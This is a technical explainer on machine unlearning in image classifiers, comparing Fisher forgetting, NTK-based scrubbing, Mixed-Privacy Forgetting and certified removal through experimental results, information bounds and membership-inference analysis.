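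## What the first Fisher forgetting experiments found

Golatkar and colleagues first tested their theory on a problem small enough to observe the distribution of weights directly. They trained logistic-regression models with 100 different random seeds, then tried to delete one of the two clusters of points that made up a class. After the full procedure, which both moved the weights and added noise, the distribution of the altered weights overlapped almost perfectly with that of the retrained weights. They applied only the noise to their deep networks, and those results were much less clear-cut.

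The deep-network experiments, published in 2020, used small versions of two image classifiers, All-CNN and ResNet-18. Each network was pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes instead of 100, or pre-trained on Lacuna-100 and fine-tuned on Lacuna-10, a new collection of faces. Lacuna-10 contains photographs of ten celebrities, with at least 500 of each, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Lacuna-100 contains 100 other celebrities. The task was to make the network forget either 100 images of one class or the whole class, and each test used three seeds.

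These tests were small even for their time. *Mixed Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (Golatkar, 2021) described removing information from the weights of a standard convolutional network as still an open problem, with initial results only at small scale.

### Forgetting 100 images

The comparison included four simpler methods. Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set alone. The negative-gradient method trains on all the data but reverses the gradient for the forget set to raise its loss. Random labelling also trains on all the data, but with shuffled labels for the forget set. Hiding disables the output for the affected class. The results below are for 100 CIFAR-10 images and All-CNN, with standard deviations over the three seeds.

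| Network | Test error (%) | Forget-set error (%) | Retain-set error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4 ± 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained | 14.6 ± 0.7 | 19.3 ± 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 13.5 ± 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Negative gradient | 13.4 ± 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random labels | 13.8 ± 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hiding | 21.0 ± 0.5 | 100.0 | 9.9 ± 0.1 |
| Fisher forgetting | 19.8 ± 2.8 | 23.3 ± 2.1 | 8.0 ± 4.3 |
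| Variational forgetting | 20.9 ± 4.8 | 6.3 ± 2.5 | 8.8 ± 5.2 |

Fisher forgetting came close to the retrained model on the 100 images to be forgotten, with 23.3% error against 19.3%. But after forgetting, the network's test error was 5.2 percentage points higher than the retrained model's, and it misclassified 8% of the images it was supposed to keep, or about 4,000.

Three of the simpler methods left the forget-set error at zero, so they failed even this basic test. Hiding had the opposite problem, causing the network to misclassify every deleted image along with the thousands of retained images in the same class.

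The variational result is odd because the altered network recognised the deleted images slightly better than the retained ones, with 6.3% error against 8.8%. By this measure, the noise had damaged the network in general rather than specifically making it forget the deleted images.

In the good Fisher result, all 100 deleted images came from one class. That class was probably harder than average, since the retrained model's error was higher on the deleted images than on the test set. Noise could therefore have hurt the whole class more than the others. The published tables give only the average error over all retained images, so readers cannot tell whether the model forgot the 100 images specifically or got worse at their whole class.

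The other tests were less favourable. Each pair of numbers in the table below gives the retrained model first and Fisher forgetting second. The retrained models had no errors on the retain set.

| Request | Network | Test error (%) | Forget-set error (%) | Retain-set error after Fisher forgetting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 images, CIFAR-10 | All-CNN | 14.6 / 19.8 | 19.3 / 23.3 | 8.0 |
| 100 images, CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 17.5 / 21.9 | 25.2 / 16.0 | 7.6 |
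| 100 images, Lacuna-10 | All-CNN | 10.3 / 14.5 | 15.3 / 8.0 | 4.8 |
| 100 images, Lacuna-10 | ResNet | 18.2 / 24.5 | 29.0 / 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Whole class, CIFAR-10 | All-CNN | 21.1 / 23.7 | 100 / 100 | 2.6 |
| Whole class, CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 22.8 / 25.8 | 100 / 100 | 3.8 |
| Whole class, Lacuna-10 | All-CNN | 18.4 / 21.0 | 100 / 100 | 3.3 |
| Whole class, Lacuna-10 | ResNet | 24.5 / 26.6 | 100 / 100 | 0.2 |

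For 100 images, Fisher forgetting cost between 4.2 and 6.3 points of test accuracy. In three of the four cases it also fell well short of the retrained model's error on the forget set. The Lacuna-10 All-CNN, for example, misclassified 8.0% of the deleted photographs but 14.5% of the test photographs. A network that treated the deleted photographs as new should have done worse on them than on the test set, as the retrained model did. So a trace of the training remained visible in the outputs, despite the loss of accuracy. (The ResNet figures for the forget set varied by about seven points between seeds, so they are rough.)

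More noise would presumably have raised the forget-set error but lowered accuracy further. All the Fisher and variational experiments used λ = 0.0000005.

### Forgetting a whole class

Deleting a class looks easier. Fisher forgetting reached the target of 100% error on the forget set every time, and its test error was only 2.1 to 3.0 points above the retrained model's. The test set still includes the deleted class, which accounts for about ten points of error in both models. If the CIFAR-10 All-CNN also misclassified every test image of that class after forgetting, its error on the other nine classes was about 15.2%, compared with 12.3% for the retrained model.

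One likely reason for the smaller loss of accuracy is that the model's owner no longer needs the weights specific to the deleted class. Noise can destroy such weights, like the filters that specialised in fives, with little harm to the rest of the network.

The simpler methods did even better on these error tests. On the CIFAR-10 All-CNN, hiding gave a test error of 21.0%, almost exactly the retrained model's 21.1%, with no errors on the retain set. The negative gradient gave a test error of 20.2% and also reached 100% error on the forget set, where random labelling reached 88.1%. Hiding would be the best method judged by error alone, but it changes only the final layer.

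Golatkar and colleagues found that the methods differed in relearn time, which they measured by training the altered networks on the complete dataset again. Networks altered by the simpler methods recovered quickly, while those altered by Fisher and variational forgetting took longer, closer to the time needed by a network that had never seen the forgotten data.

This is evidence that the noise removed something that hiding left in place, although general damage also slows relearning. Damaging a network by the same amount without targeting the class would have helped separate the two effects.

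### How deletion can draw attention to the deleted data

The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to hide information draws attention to it. In unlearning, this means that the altered network behaves so strangely on the deleted examples that an attacker can identify them. The name comes from Barbra Streisand's 2003 lawsuit to have an aerial photograph of her house removed from a public collection, which made the photograph famous.

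Golatkar and colleagues looked for it in the entropy of the network's answers, which measures how uncertain the network is. Entropy is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class. With ten classes, it peaks at about 2.3 nats, when every class gets 10%. The original network was very confident about the forget set, as it was about the rest of its training data. The retrained network was less confident, but its entropies still varied from image to image, as they do for any new photographs.

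After random labelling, by contrast, the network's output entropies on the deleted images clustered around the value for pure guessing. An attacker could search a set of photographs for those with entropies near that value, and so learn which ones somebody wanted to delete. The altered network may then reveal more about the deleted images than the original did. After Fisher or variational forgetting, the entropies looked more like those of the retrained network.

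Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, trained an attack to tell training images from test images by the entropy of the network's outputs, then applied it to the forget set. The target is the attack's accuracy on a network retrained without those images. Higher accuracy means that the deleted images still look like training data, and much lower accuracy means that they look less like training data than new images do. The paper reports that Fisher forgetting may cause the second problem.

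Li and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning: Taxonomy, Metrics, Applications, Challenges, and Prospects*, use the term more broadly, for excessive unlearning that shifts the weights enough for an attacker to notice. An attacker with both the original and unlearned models gains a further advantage by comparing their outputs. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) describes an attack that uses this comparison to decide whether an example was in the original training set. The attack reached an AUC of 89% even on a model that generalised well. Matching the retrained model exactly doesn't prevent this, because the change in outputs is itself a clue. In the CIFAR-10 test, the original All-CNN got every deleted image right, while the retrained one got 19.3% of them wrong.

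Unlearning can also make the retained data less private. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) reports that when an All-CNN unlearned 5% of CIFAR-10, its predictions shifted less on retained training images than on images it had never seen. Someone who can observe the shift can use a stable prediction as a sign that an image was in the training data.

### What thousands of nats mean

Unlike the simpler methods, Fisher and variational forgetting give an upper bound on residual information. For the 100 CIFAR-10 images, the bound for All-CNN was 33,400 nats after Fisher forgetting and 21,600 after variational forgetting. Across all the experiments, the bound ranged from 2,600 nats to 458,100 nats, with the highest value for Fisher forgetting of a whole CIFAR-10 class with All-CNN.

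Membership inference gives these numbers a practical meaning. Suppose an attacker sees one set of weights, with even odds that it came from the altered network or from the reference network. Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms*, analyse a game of this kind for a single training example. The attacker's best possible accuracy is

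½(1 + TV),

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Pinsker's inequality limits it:

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

At 0.02 nats, the total variation distance is at most 0.1, so no attack can be right more than 55% of the time. At 0.5 nats the limit is 75%. At 2 nats it reaches 100%, so the inequality no longer constrains the attack.

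Another inequality, Bretagnolle–Huber, remains below 100% for larger values. In the form given in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), it is

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)).

This limits the attacker's accuracy to 96.5% at 2 nats and 99.999% at 10 nats. At 3,000 nats, the limit has more than 1,300 nines after the decimal point. So even the smallest bounds in the 2020 experiments put no practical limit on the accuracy of a membership test.

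These figures also do not prove that an attack would succeed, because the bound assumes an attacker who knows the random seed. If the original and retrained networks received noise of the same shape, 33,400 nats would mean that their weights lay 258 standard deviations of the noise apart. An attacker who knew the seed and could rerun the training with and without the forget set could then tell the two networks apart with near certainty.

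Spread over 100 images, the bound of 33,400 nats averages 334 nats per image. The answer to whether an image was in the training data is yes or no, so it carries at most 0.69 nats. The average is hundreds of times larger, so the bound doesn't rule out recovering that answer. Because the bound covers the forget set as a whole, one unusual image could also account for far more than the average.

The bound is more informative about copying. It averages 334 nats per image, or about 60 bytes, while an uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes up 3,072 bytes. If the bound is accurate, an attacker could not extract exact copies of all 100 images from the remaining information, but that information could still include each image's label and a much cruder description of the image.

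Golatkar and colleagues also varied the forget set for a ResNet from a single image to a whole class of 404 images, and found that the bound rose with the number of images at any fixed λ. Increasing λ lowered the bound but raised the error on the retained images. In the main Fisher forgetting experiments, the bound was 4 to 14 times as large for a whole class as for 100 images.

On CIFAR-10, where a whole class has 5,000 images, that growth is slower than the forget set's, and the All-CNN bound fell from 334 nats per image to about 92. Much of the gap for 100 images may have come from the two training runs drifting apart, which would have happened whichever images were missing. The bound counts any difference between the weights, so it includes such drift along with information about the deleted images. A later bound on what can be learned from the outputs is much smaller, partly because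 it ignores weight differences that don't change the outputs.

The estimates are rough. The value of 33,400, for example, has a standard deviation of 16,700. The results table describes its figures as averages over three seeds, but the paper's appendix mentions only one seed for the bound. The calculation also requires the retrained network, so an owner who uses unlearning to avoid retraining would have no estimate to show the person who requested the deletion.

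## Moving the weights before adding noise

Fisher forgetting adds noise without first moving the trained weights, so the noise must hide their whole distance from the retrained weights. In their 2020 follow-up, *Forgetting Outside the Box*, Golatkar and colleagues first move the weights towards the retrained ones, then add noise to hide the remaining error. Because the KL bound depends on the squared gap, a move that covers 90% of the gap gives the same bound with one hundredth of the noise variance and added loss.

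### A network that is linear in its weights

A deep network's outputs depend on its weights in a complicated way, but very small changes of the weights have nearly proportional effects. The linearised network treats the effects as exactly proportional:

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + J(x)(w − w₀).

Here w₀ stands for the pre-trained weights and f₀(x) for the pre-trained network's outputs on image x. J(x) contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight, computed at w₀. The approximate outputs are linear in the weights but highly non-linear in the image. The approximation suits fine-tuning, which usually leaves the weights close to their pre-trained values.

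With a squared-error loss, there is an exact formula for the result of training this network. Let J stack the rows for all training examples, one row per example and class, and let Y and f₀ stack the labels and the pre-trained outputs. If there are more weights than rows, many settings of the weights will usually fit every label exactly. Gradient descent from w₀ ends at the closest one:

w = w₀ + J'Θ⁻¹(Y − f₀), with Θ = JJ'.

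The matrix Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Each entry is the inner product of two rows of J and measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. In theory, very wide networks train almost exactly like their linear approximations. Golatkar and colleagues apply the same algebra to networks of ordinary width and rely on pre-training to keep the approximation accurate.

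### The scrubbing formula, term by term

Training on the retain set alone gives the same formula with the forget set's rows left out. Subtracting one solution from the other gives the move:

h(w) = w − P J_f' M V, where

V = (Y_f − f₀(D_f)) − Θ_rf'Θ_rr⁻¹(Y_r − f₀(D_r)),

M = (Θ_ff − Θ_rf'Θ_rr⁻¹Θ_rf)⁻¹,

P = I − J_r'Θ_rr⁻¹J_r.

The subscripts r and f mark the retain set D_r and the forget set D_f, so Θ_rf pairs retained examples with deleted ones. (The published formula has two signs reversed, and Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-NTK*, repeat them. The version here follows from the two training solutions.)

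V is the error that the linear model, retrained on only the retain set, would make on the forget set. If that model would predict the deleted labels perfectly, V is zero and the weights don't change. J_f' converts these errors into weight changes. P then removes every component that lies in the span of the retained examples' gradients, so the move leaves all retain-set outputs unchanged. This projection shortens the deleted examples' gradients, which may also overlap, and M rescales them so that each deleted example's output changes by the right amount.

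For example, suppose a model has two weights that start at zero, where it outputs zero. The retained example has gradient (1, 0) and label 1, and the deleted one has gradient (1, 0.5) and label 2. Training on both gives the weights (1, 2), and training on the retained example alone gives (1, 0). The retrained model predicts 1 for the deleted example, so V = 2 − 1 = 1. The projection turns the gradient (1, 0.5) into (0, 0.5), and M is 1/(1.25 − 1) = 4. The product of the projected gradient, M and V is (0, 2), and subtracting it from (1, 2) gives the retrained model's weights, (1, 0).

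M becomes very large when a deleted example closely resembles the retained ones. With a gradient of (1, 0.01), M would be 10,000, and a small error in the gradients could move the weights far from where they should go.

### Why the Newton step fails

In the same example, the loss on the retained example is ½(w₁ − 1)², where w₁ is the first weight. Its gradient is zero at (1, 2), so a Newton step would not move the weights, and the deleted example's influence would stay in the second weight. The Hessian also has no inverse, because the loss has zero curvature in the direction of the second weight.

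That direction is the model's null space on the retain set, meaning the directions in which the weights can move without changing any retain-set output. A network with many more weights than training examples has a very large null space. The Hessian, which is J_r'J_r for a linearised network, contains no information about where in the null space training would end. The kernel formula does, because gradient descent moves the weights only along the gradients of the examples it uses. The retrained weights therefore have the same null-space position as w₀. For a linear model that fits all its data exactly, the whole move simplifies to

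h(w) = w − P(w − w₀).

Moving the weights undoes the part of training that the retained examples' gradients cannot account for. In the example, this part is the second weight's change from 0 to 2.

Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, prove a more general version of the failure. Their result covers any method that moves the weights using the loss gradients on the retain set and the forget set, multiplied by any matrices without negative eigenvalues, and then adds noise with mean zero. If the model fits every training label exactly and each example's loss is then at its minimum, both gradients are zero and the method only adds noise. The usual classification loss never reaches its minimum, so the theorem describes a limiting case, but unlearning often starts close to that limit.

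Block and colleagues instead look for the simplest model that fits the retain set, moving the weights in directions orthogonal to the retained examples' gradients. If "simplest" means closest to w₀, the solution for a linearised network is the projection above. In a real network the linear approximation holds only for small weight changes, so their algorithm alternates between these moves and ordinary training steps on the retain set. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) uses a similar projection to raise the loss on the forget set, moving the weights only in directions orthogonal to the gradients of a small sample of retained examples.

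Weight decay also makes the Newton step work. If training includes a penalty of ½κ‖w − w₀‖², the loss has some curvature in every direction, and the penalty has a non-zero gradient even where the data loss has none. A Newton step on the penalised retain-set loss is then exact for a linearised network. The kernel version adds κ to the diagonal of Θ, gives the same result, and needs a much smaller matrix when there are few examples.

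### Adjustments for real networks

Golatkar and colleagues fine-tuned with a weight decay of κ = 0.1, 200 times the value they used in pre-training, and pulled the weights towards w₀ instead of zero. This keeps the network in the region where the linear approximation works. It also requires the owner to prepare for deletion requests before training begins.

The formula still needed three adjustments. Computing the gradients at the trained weights gave a better direction than computing them at w₀, although the two should agree if the network is linear. The formula for the usual classification loss includes that loss's curvature, but leaving it out worked better. The linear model also predicted too short a move, so Golatkar and colleagues lengthened it. They calculated where linear training would end with and without the forget set, and treated the line between these two points as the short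 side of an isosceles trapezium whose long side joins the real network's original and retrained weights. They give no guarantee that this guess is accurate.

After the move, the method adds Gaussian noise with covariance λF⁻¹, where F is the Fisher information matrix on the retain set at the new weights. The noise has the same shape as in the Fisher forgetting experiments, but the gap it must mask is smaller.

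### What an attacker can learn from outputs

Golatkar and colleagues set out a chain of inequalities for an attacker with black-box access. Let I(a; b) be the mutual information between a and b, which is how many nats b reveals about a on average, and let y be whatever the attacker wants to know about the forget set. Then

I(y; outputs) ≤ I(forget set; outputs) ≤ I(forget set; weights).

The first quantity is the information the attacker recovers, the second is the black-box limit, and the third is the white-box limit. The first inequality holds because y is only one attribute of the forget set, and the second holds because the outputs are computed from the weights.

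The black-box limit is hard to calculate directly, but the same-seed comparison with a retrained network again gives an upper bound. Noise with covariance Σ on the weights causes roughly Gaussian noise on the outputs, with covariance JΣJ', where J now contains the gradients for the attacker's queries. If the altered and retrained networks have the same Σ and J, the two bounds are

white-box: ½E[Δw'Σ⁻¹Δw],

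black-box: ½E[Δf'(JΣJ')⁻¹Δf].

Δw is the gap between the two networks' weights before noise, and Δf is the gap between their outputs on the queries. (The paper omits the factor of ½, which makes its bounds twice as loose.)

The white-box bound adds up contributions from every weight, while the black-box bound adds up contributions from every output the attacker sees. A 1% mismatch in noise variances adds about 250 nats to the white-box bound for ten million weights, but only about 0.0001 nats to the black-box bound for a single query with five classes. The black-box bound grows as the attacker submits more queries, and Golatkar and colleagues leave open whether unlimited queries would reveal as much as the weights.

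The null space also lowers the black-box bound, because weight errors in it don't change the output. Suppose two weights affect the output only through their sum, and the altered network has one weight too high by 1 and the other too low by 1. With a noise variance of 0.01 on each, the white-box bound is 100 nats. The black-box bound is zero because the two errors cancel, leaving no output gap.

But similar outputs do not guarantee that little information leaks, because the bound depends on the output gap relative to the output noise, and the noise is small when the query's gradient is small. An output gap of 0.01 contributes 0.005 nats if the noise in the output has a standard deviation of 0.1, but 12.5 nats if the standard deviation is 0.002. An attacker could therefore search for images on which the weight noise barely affects the output. In the experiments, images from the forget set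 leaked more than retained or test images, even though nobody had designed them as attacks.

### Deleting 25 images out of 500

For the main tests, Golatkar and colleagues took 100 training images from each of the first five classes of CIFAR-10 or Lacuna-10 and deleted 25 images of one class. They used All-CNN and ResNet-18, pre-trained on the related 100-class datasets, and ran each experiment three times.

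In the paper's graphs, the new method's error on the forget, retain and test sets fell within the range of the retrained models. Fisher forgetting could match the retrained model's forget-set error only with much higher error on the other two sets. Golatkar and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the original and retrained weights, which required enough noise to erase information about the retained images as well. The membership attack identified the deleted images about as often after the new method as after retraining, but less often after Fisher forgetting, which is a sign of the Streisand effect. Fine-tuning on the retain set did poorly on every test.

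They also measured outputs along the straight line from the original weights to the altered ones. The difference from the retrained model's outputs shrank steadily on the forget set until the end of the move and hardly changed on the retain set, which is what the projection should achieve. The error rates are weaker evidence for the move because each of the 25 deleted images changes the forget-set error by four percentage points, and three runs give only a rough idea of the retrained model's range.

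Moving the weights still leaves a trade-off between forgetting and accuracy, since more noise lowered both information bounds but raised test error. At the same test error, the black-box bound for one query was orders of magnitude smaller than the white-box bound.

*The Unseen Threat* repeated the comparison with a ResNet-18 trained on 1,000 images from five CIFAR-10 classes, making it forget half of one class. These networks were not pre-trained, so the linear approximation was less justified. The last column shows how often a membership attack failed to recognise a deleted image as training data.

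| Network | Retain accuracy (%) | Forget-set error (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Attack failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9 | 0.0 | 95.4 | 4.7 |
| Retrained | 100.0 | 8.3 | 94.8 | 27.0 |
| One-step Newton update | 99.6 | 14.0 | 91.8 | 58.2 |
| Fisher forgetting | 92.7 | 12.7 | 88.8 | 47.3 |
| NTK method | 99.9 | 7.0 | 95.4 | 16.0 |

The NTK method lost no accuracy and came within 1.3 points of the retrained model's forget-set error. Fisher forgetting lowered test accuracy by six points, and the attack failed far more often on its model than on the retrained one, which again suggests the Streisand effect. The Newton update overshot rather than leaving the weights unchanged, presumably because dividing small gradients by near-zero curvature gives large steps.

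The NTK method still left traces of the deleted images in the network. The attack failed on only 16% of them, against 27% for the retrained model. The altered network also recognised slightly distorted copies of the deleted images more often than the retrained one. *The Unseen Threat* attributes this to the linear approximation, which leaves out the nonlinear part of the network's response.

### The memory limit

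The calculation uses a kernel with one row for each pairing of a retained image with a class. With 475 images and five classes, the kernel has 2,375 rows and takes up about 23 megabytes. The full CIFAR-10 training set would need about 500,000 rows and a terabyte. The gradients take up more space than the kernel, about 80 gigabytes for 500 images, five classes and eight million weights. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge that their method could not yet handle production-scale models, and suggest computing the projection incrementally instead of storing it all at once.

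Li and colleagues save memory by fine-tuning and unlearning only 0.05% to 4.88% of the weights. In convolutional networks, these are the weights of the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals. In vision transformers, another type of image classifier, they are short learned prompts added to the network's internal inputs. This extends the method to networks of 88 million weights and datasets of 5,000 images.

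With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and one class to delete, a MobileNetV2 network treated with this method scored 80.8% on the retain set and 70.0% on new images, compared with 85.3% and 71.8% for the retrained model. Training the network on random labels for the deleted class gave nearly the same accuracy on new images, 69.3%, but only 66.9% on the retain set. The gap from retraining was wider for the largest transformer, trained on 20 classes with 50 images each, which scored 23.3% on new images, compared with 30.3% after retraining.

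Both the altered and retrained models had 0% accuracy on the deleted class in these two tests. However, the method leaves more than 95% of the weights unchanged, and these may already contain information relevant to that class. When Li and colleagues fitted a new output layer to the largest pre-trained transformer, the resulting model identified almost every image in the class they planned to delete.

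### Keeping deletable data in a linear part

The 2020 method approximates a non-linear network with a linear one and must add noise to hide the approximation error. Mixed-Privacy Forgetting (Golatkar, 2021) avoids this error by making part of the network linear from the start.

The owner first divides the training data into core data, which will never need deleting, and user data, which might. The core data could be ImageNet or another public collection. The owner trains the core weights c on the core data in the usual way, then freezes them and trains a second set of weights, u, on the user data. The complete model is

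f(x) = f_c(x) + J_c(x)u,

where J_c(x) contains the core network's gradients for image x. The loss for the user weights is the average of ½‖f(x) − y‖², plus a penalty of ½κ‖u‖². All the information from the user data is in u, so setting u to zero deletes every user's data at once and leaves the core network intact.

Deleting only some of the user data takes a Newton step. The loss is quadratic and the penalty gives it curvature in every direction, so the exact answer is u − H⁻¹g, where H and g are the Hessian and gradient of the retain-set loss. H is too large to store, but the step v = H⁻¹g is also the minimum of

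½v'Hv − g'v.

The owner can find this minimum with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. In the earlier example of deleting the 10 from 1, 2, 3 and 10, the minimum of 1.5v² − 6v is at v = 2, which gives the same step from 4 to 2. For a network, calculating v'Hv requires only the product J_c(x)v for each image, which takes about twice as much computation as running the network normally. Because the descent stops before the exact minimum, the method then adds noise with the same variance σ² to every user weight.

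Golatkar compared two ways of running the descent. One calculates g exactly, with a single pass over the retain set, and samples images only for the curvature. The other samples images for both, which amounts to fine-tuning on the retain set. Both worked, but for the same number of steps, calculating g exactly left less information about the forgotten data and gave lower test error. Fine-tuning worked here because a quadratic loss with a penalty has only one minimum, so training on the retain set leads there from any starting point. It failed in the 2020 experiments because a non-linear network can fit the retain set without moving away from its old weights.

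### What the information bound guarantees

Golatkar also proves a bound on the information that remains after a series of equal-sized deletion requests:

[γ^τ c₀(c₁r²/σ² + d) + c₂/(Bσ²)] / [1 − (1 + a)γ^τ].

Here τ is the number of descent steps per request, B the number of images in each step, r the fraction of the data in each request and d the number of user weights. The constants c₀, c₁ and c₂ depend on the problem, and a is a small positive number that keeps the denominator positive. The rate γ equals 1 − κ²/β², where β is the greatest curvature of the loss.

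The first term shrinks exponentially with more steps. The second comes from the randomness of sampled gradients, and only larger batches or more noise reduce it. The bound does not depend on the number of requests. Processing each new request also corrects most of the error and noise left by earlier ones, so the error and noise don't accumulate. The proof assumes that at least half the original data remain. It covers only the final weights, so an attacker who had saved earlier versions could learn more.

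The exponential decay can be slow. If κ is 1% of β, then γ is 0.9999. With ten million user weights, the γ^τ d part of the bound, ignoring constants, takes about 161,000 steps to fall below 1 nat. Three passes over 20,000 images in batches of 64 take fewer than 1,000 steps, so the theorem alone would guarantee very little in that case. A larger κ speeds up forgetting but constrains the user weights more tightly, and in the experiments too large a κ reduced accuracy.

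### Accuracy at a larger scale

The experiments used a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and six image collections, including objects, indoor scenes, dogs, birds and aircraft. Golatkar deleted 10% of the training data in ten requests. On the object and aircraft collections, each request took two or three passes over the data, compared with 50 for retraining, so forgetting was 16 to 25 times as fast. The appendix lists four passes for three of the six collections, which is 12.5 times as fast. The altered model matched the retrained one on error rates, relearn time, output differences and a membership attack, whereas the model with Fisher noise did not.

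The paper plots accuracy and remaining information but doesn't tabulate them, and it describes the linear model's accuracy as comparable to that of ordinary fine-tuning. *LQF* (Achille, Golatkar and colleagues, 2020) gives figures for a closely related model. Across the image collections tested, that model's median test error was 12% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, so an error of 10% would become 11.2%. Plain linearisation raised the error by 47%, and training only a new output layer raised it by 71%.

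Mixed-Privacy Forgetting uses two of LQF's three improvements, a squared-error loss and a modified activation function. It omits the third, which uses a Kronecker-factored approximation of the Fisher information matrix to speed up training in directions of low curvature. This speedup matters more for linear models because their curvature never changes. In an ordinary network, the ratio of highest to lowest curvature fell from 1,482 to 180 during training, which made the later steps easier. Mixed-Privacy Forgetting therefore probably increases errors by 12% to 47%.

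Golatkar also used a weaker penalty when comparing the model's accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning (κ = 0.00001, according to the appendix) than in the forgetting experiments (κ = 0.0005 or 0.001). The graphs therefore do not show that one model achieved both the best reported accuracy and the best reported forgetting.

### What linear user weights give up

Because the core network is frozen, user data can change how the model combines its existing features but cannot teach it new ones. This limitation matters most when the user's task differs from the core data. Golatkar found that adding 30% of the aircraft images to the core data improved both accuracy and forgetting on the aircraft task. But those images then became permanent, so the method could no longer delete them.

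Achille and colleagues found that their linear model outperformed ordinary fine-tuning when training data were scarce, probably because the restriction gave it less freedom to fit accidental details.

An owner must also choose this design before training on any user data. The method cannot delete an image from an ordinary network that is already trained.

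## Noisy Newton steps with a guarantee

An owner would have to know the constants in Mixed-Privacy Forgetting's information bound before using it to set the noise. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) studies a simpler class of models, for which the owner can calculate everything needed. Its method, certified removal, takes a Newton step, calculates a limit on the remaining error, and relies on noise large enough to hide an error of that size. For linear models such as logistic regression, the result satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning.

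Even a tiny error in removing an example can reveal that it was in the training data, unless noise masks the error. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which every training example has its own feature. If training starts from zero, the weight for a feature becomes non-zero only when its example is in the data. An update that shrinks this weight almost to zero still reveals that the example was there.

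### A limit on the leftover gradient

The training loss is the sum of the losses on n examples plus a weight-decay penalty of ½κn‖w‖². To delete one example, the owner computes

h(w) = w + H⁻¹Δ,

where H is the Hessian of the retain-set loss and Δ is the gradient of the deleted example's loss plus its share of the penalty, κw. This is the Newton step from Fisher forgetting, written in terms of the deleted data.

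If the step reached the minimum exactly, the gradient of the retain-set loss would be zero there. Guo and colleagues prove that the length of the leftover gradient is at most

r = 4γC² / (κ²(n − 1)).

C is the greatest length of any example's loss gradient, and γ is an upper bound on how fast the second derivative of the loss can change. In least-squares regression the second derivative is constant, so γ is zero, the step is exact, and the method needs no noise.

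This bound is finite because weight decay makes the loss strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The curvature is at least κ(n − 1) everywhere, so the Newton step can be no longer than 2C/(κ(n − 1)), and the leftover gradient grows with the square of the step's length. Without weight decay, the bound would be infinite for a model with more weights than examples.

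For logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, C is 1 and γ is 1/4, so the bound is 1/(κ²(n − 1)). With 10,001 examples, it equals 1 at κ = 0.01 and 100 at κ = 0.001. The model's owner can compute a much smaller bound from the step actually taken. In a test on handwritten 3s and 8s, this bound was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case one, though still far above the true leftover gradient. The longest steps came from removing oddly shaped digits and the shortest from removing typical ones, so removing unusual examples uses up more of the error the guarantee allows.

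The Newton step also needs information about the data that remain. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, show that different datasets can produce the same trained model but require very different models after the same deletion. For example, a model that predicts the average learns 5 from both {0, 10} and {0, 5, 10}. Deleting the 10 should give 0 for the first dataset and 2.5 for the second. Certified removal avoids this problem because the owner either keeps the retain set or stores the Hessian at training time.

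### Noise in the training objective

Guo and colleagues add their noise before training, by drawing a random vector b and adding b'w to the loss. Suppose that one entry of b is 0.7 and the Newton step leaves a gradient of 0.1 in that coordinate. Retraining with an entry of 0.6 would have produced exactly the same weights. If the noise distribution makes 0.6 and 0.7 almost equally likely, an observer can hardly tell whether the weights came from the Newton step or from retraining. Strong convexity also matters here because it ensures that each b leads to a single set of weights.

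With Gaussian noise, each entry of b needs a standard deviation of cr/ε, where δ = 1.5e^(−c²/2). For δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4. Leftover gradients add up over successive deletions, so the owner keeps a running total of their bounds and retrains when the total exceeds the amount the noise can hide.

The model therefore loses accuracy when it is trained, even if nobody ever requests a deletion. On LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, Guo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from a network pre-trained on public images. Supporting more than 10,000 deletions out of a million images at ε = 1 lowered test accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining.

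The guarantee in that test covers only the linear layer. When the feature network has also learned from private data, Guo and colleagues train it with differential privacy and add its ε to the linear layer's. On photographs of house numbers, at a total ε of about 0.1 for ten deletions, this method reached 71.2% accuracy, while a network trained entirely with differential privacy reached 22.7%.

### Noise on the output

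Sekhari and colleagues (2021) take a similar Newton step but add the noise afterwards, directly to the weights. *Deep Unlearning via Randomized Conditionally Independent Hessians* (Mehta, Pal and colleagues, 2022) describes the noise as Gaussian, with a variance that depends on n, ε, δ and the smoothness and convexity constants of the loss. For one deletion, the noise raises the loss by an amount proportional to √d/n², where d is the number of weights. The factor 1/n² comes from the error in the weights, which shrinks at that rate because the leftover gradient shrinks as 1/n while the curvature of the summed loss grows with n.

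Adding noise to the output lets the owner use an ordinary, noise-free model until someone requests deletion. The guarantee is then relative to a retrained model with the same noise added. But this noise is equally strong in every direction. By contrast, noise b in the training objective shifts the weights by roughly −H⁻¹b, so a direction with 100 times the curvature gets only 1/10,000 of the variance. This protects the model's most sensitive directions even more than the noise in Fisher forgetting does.

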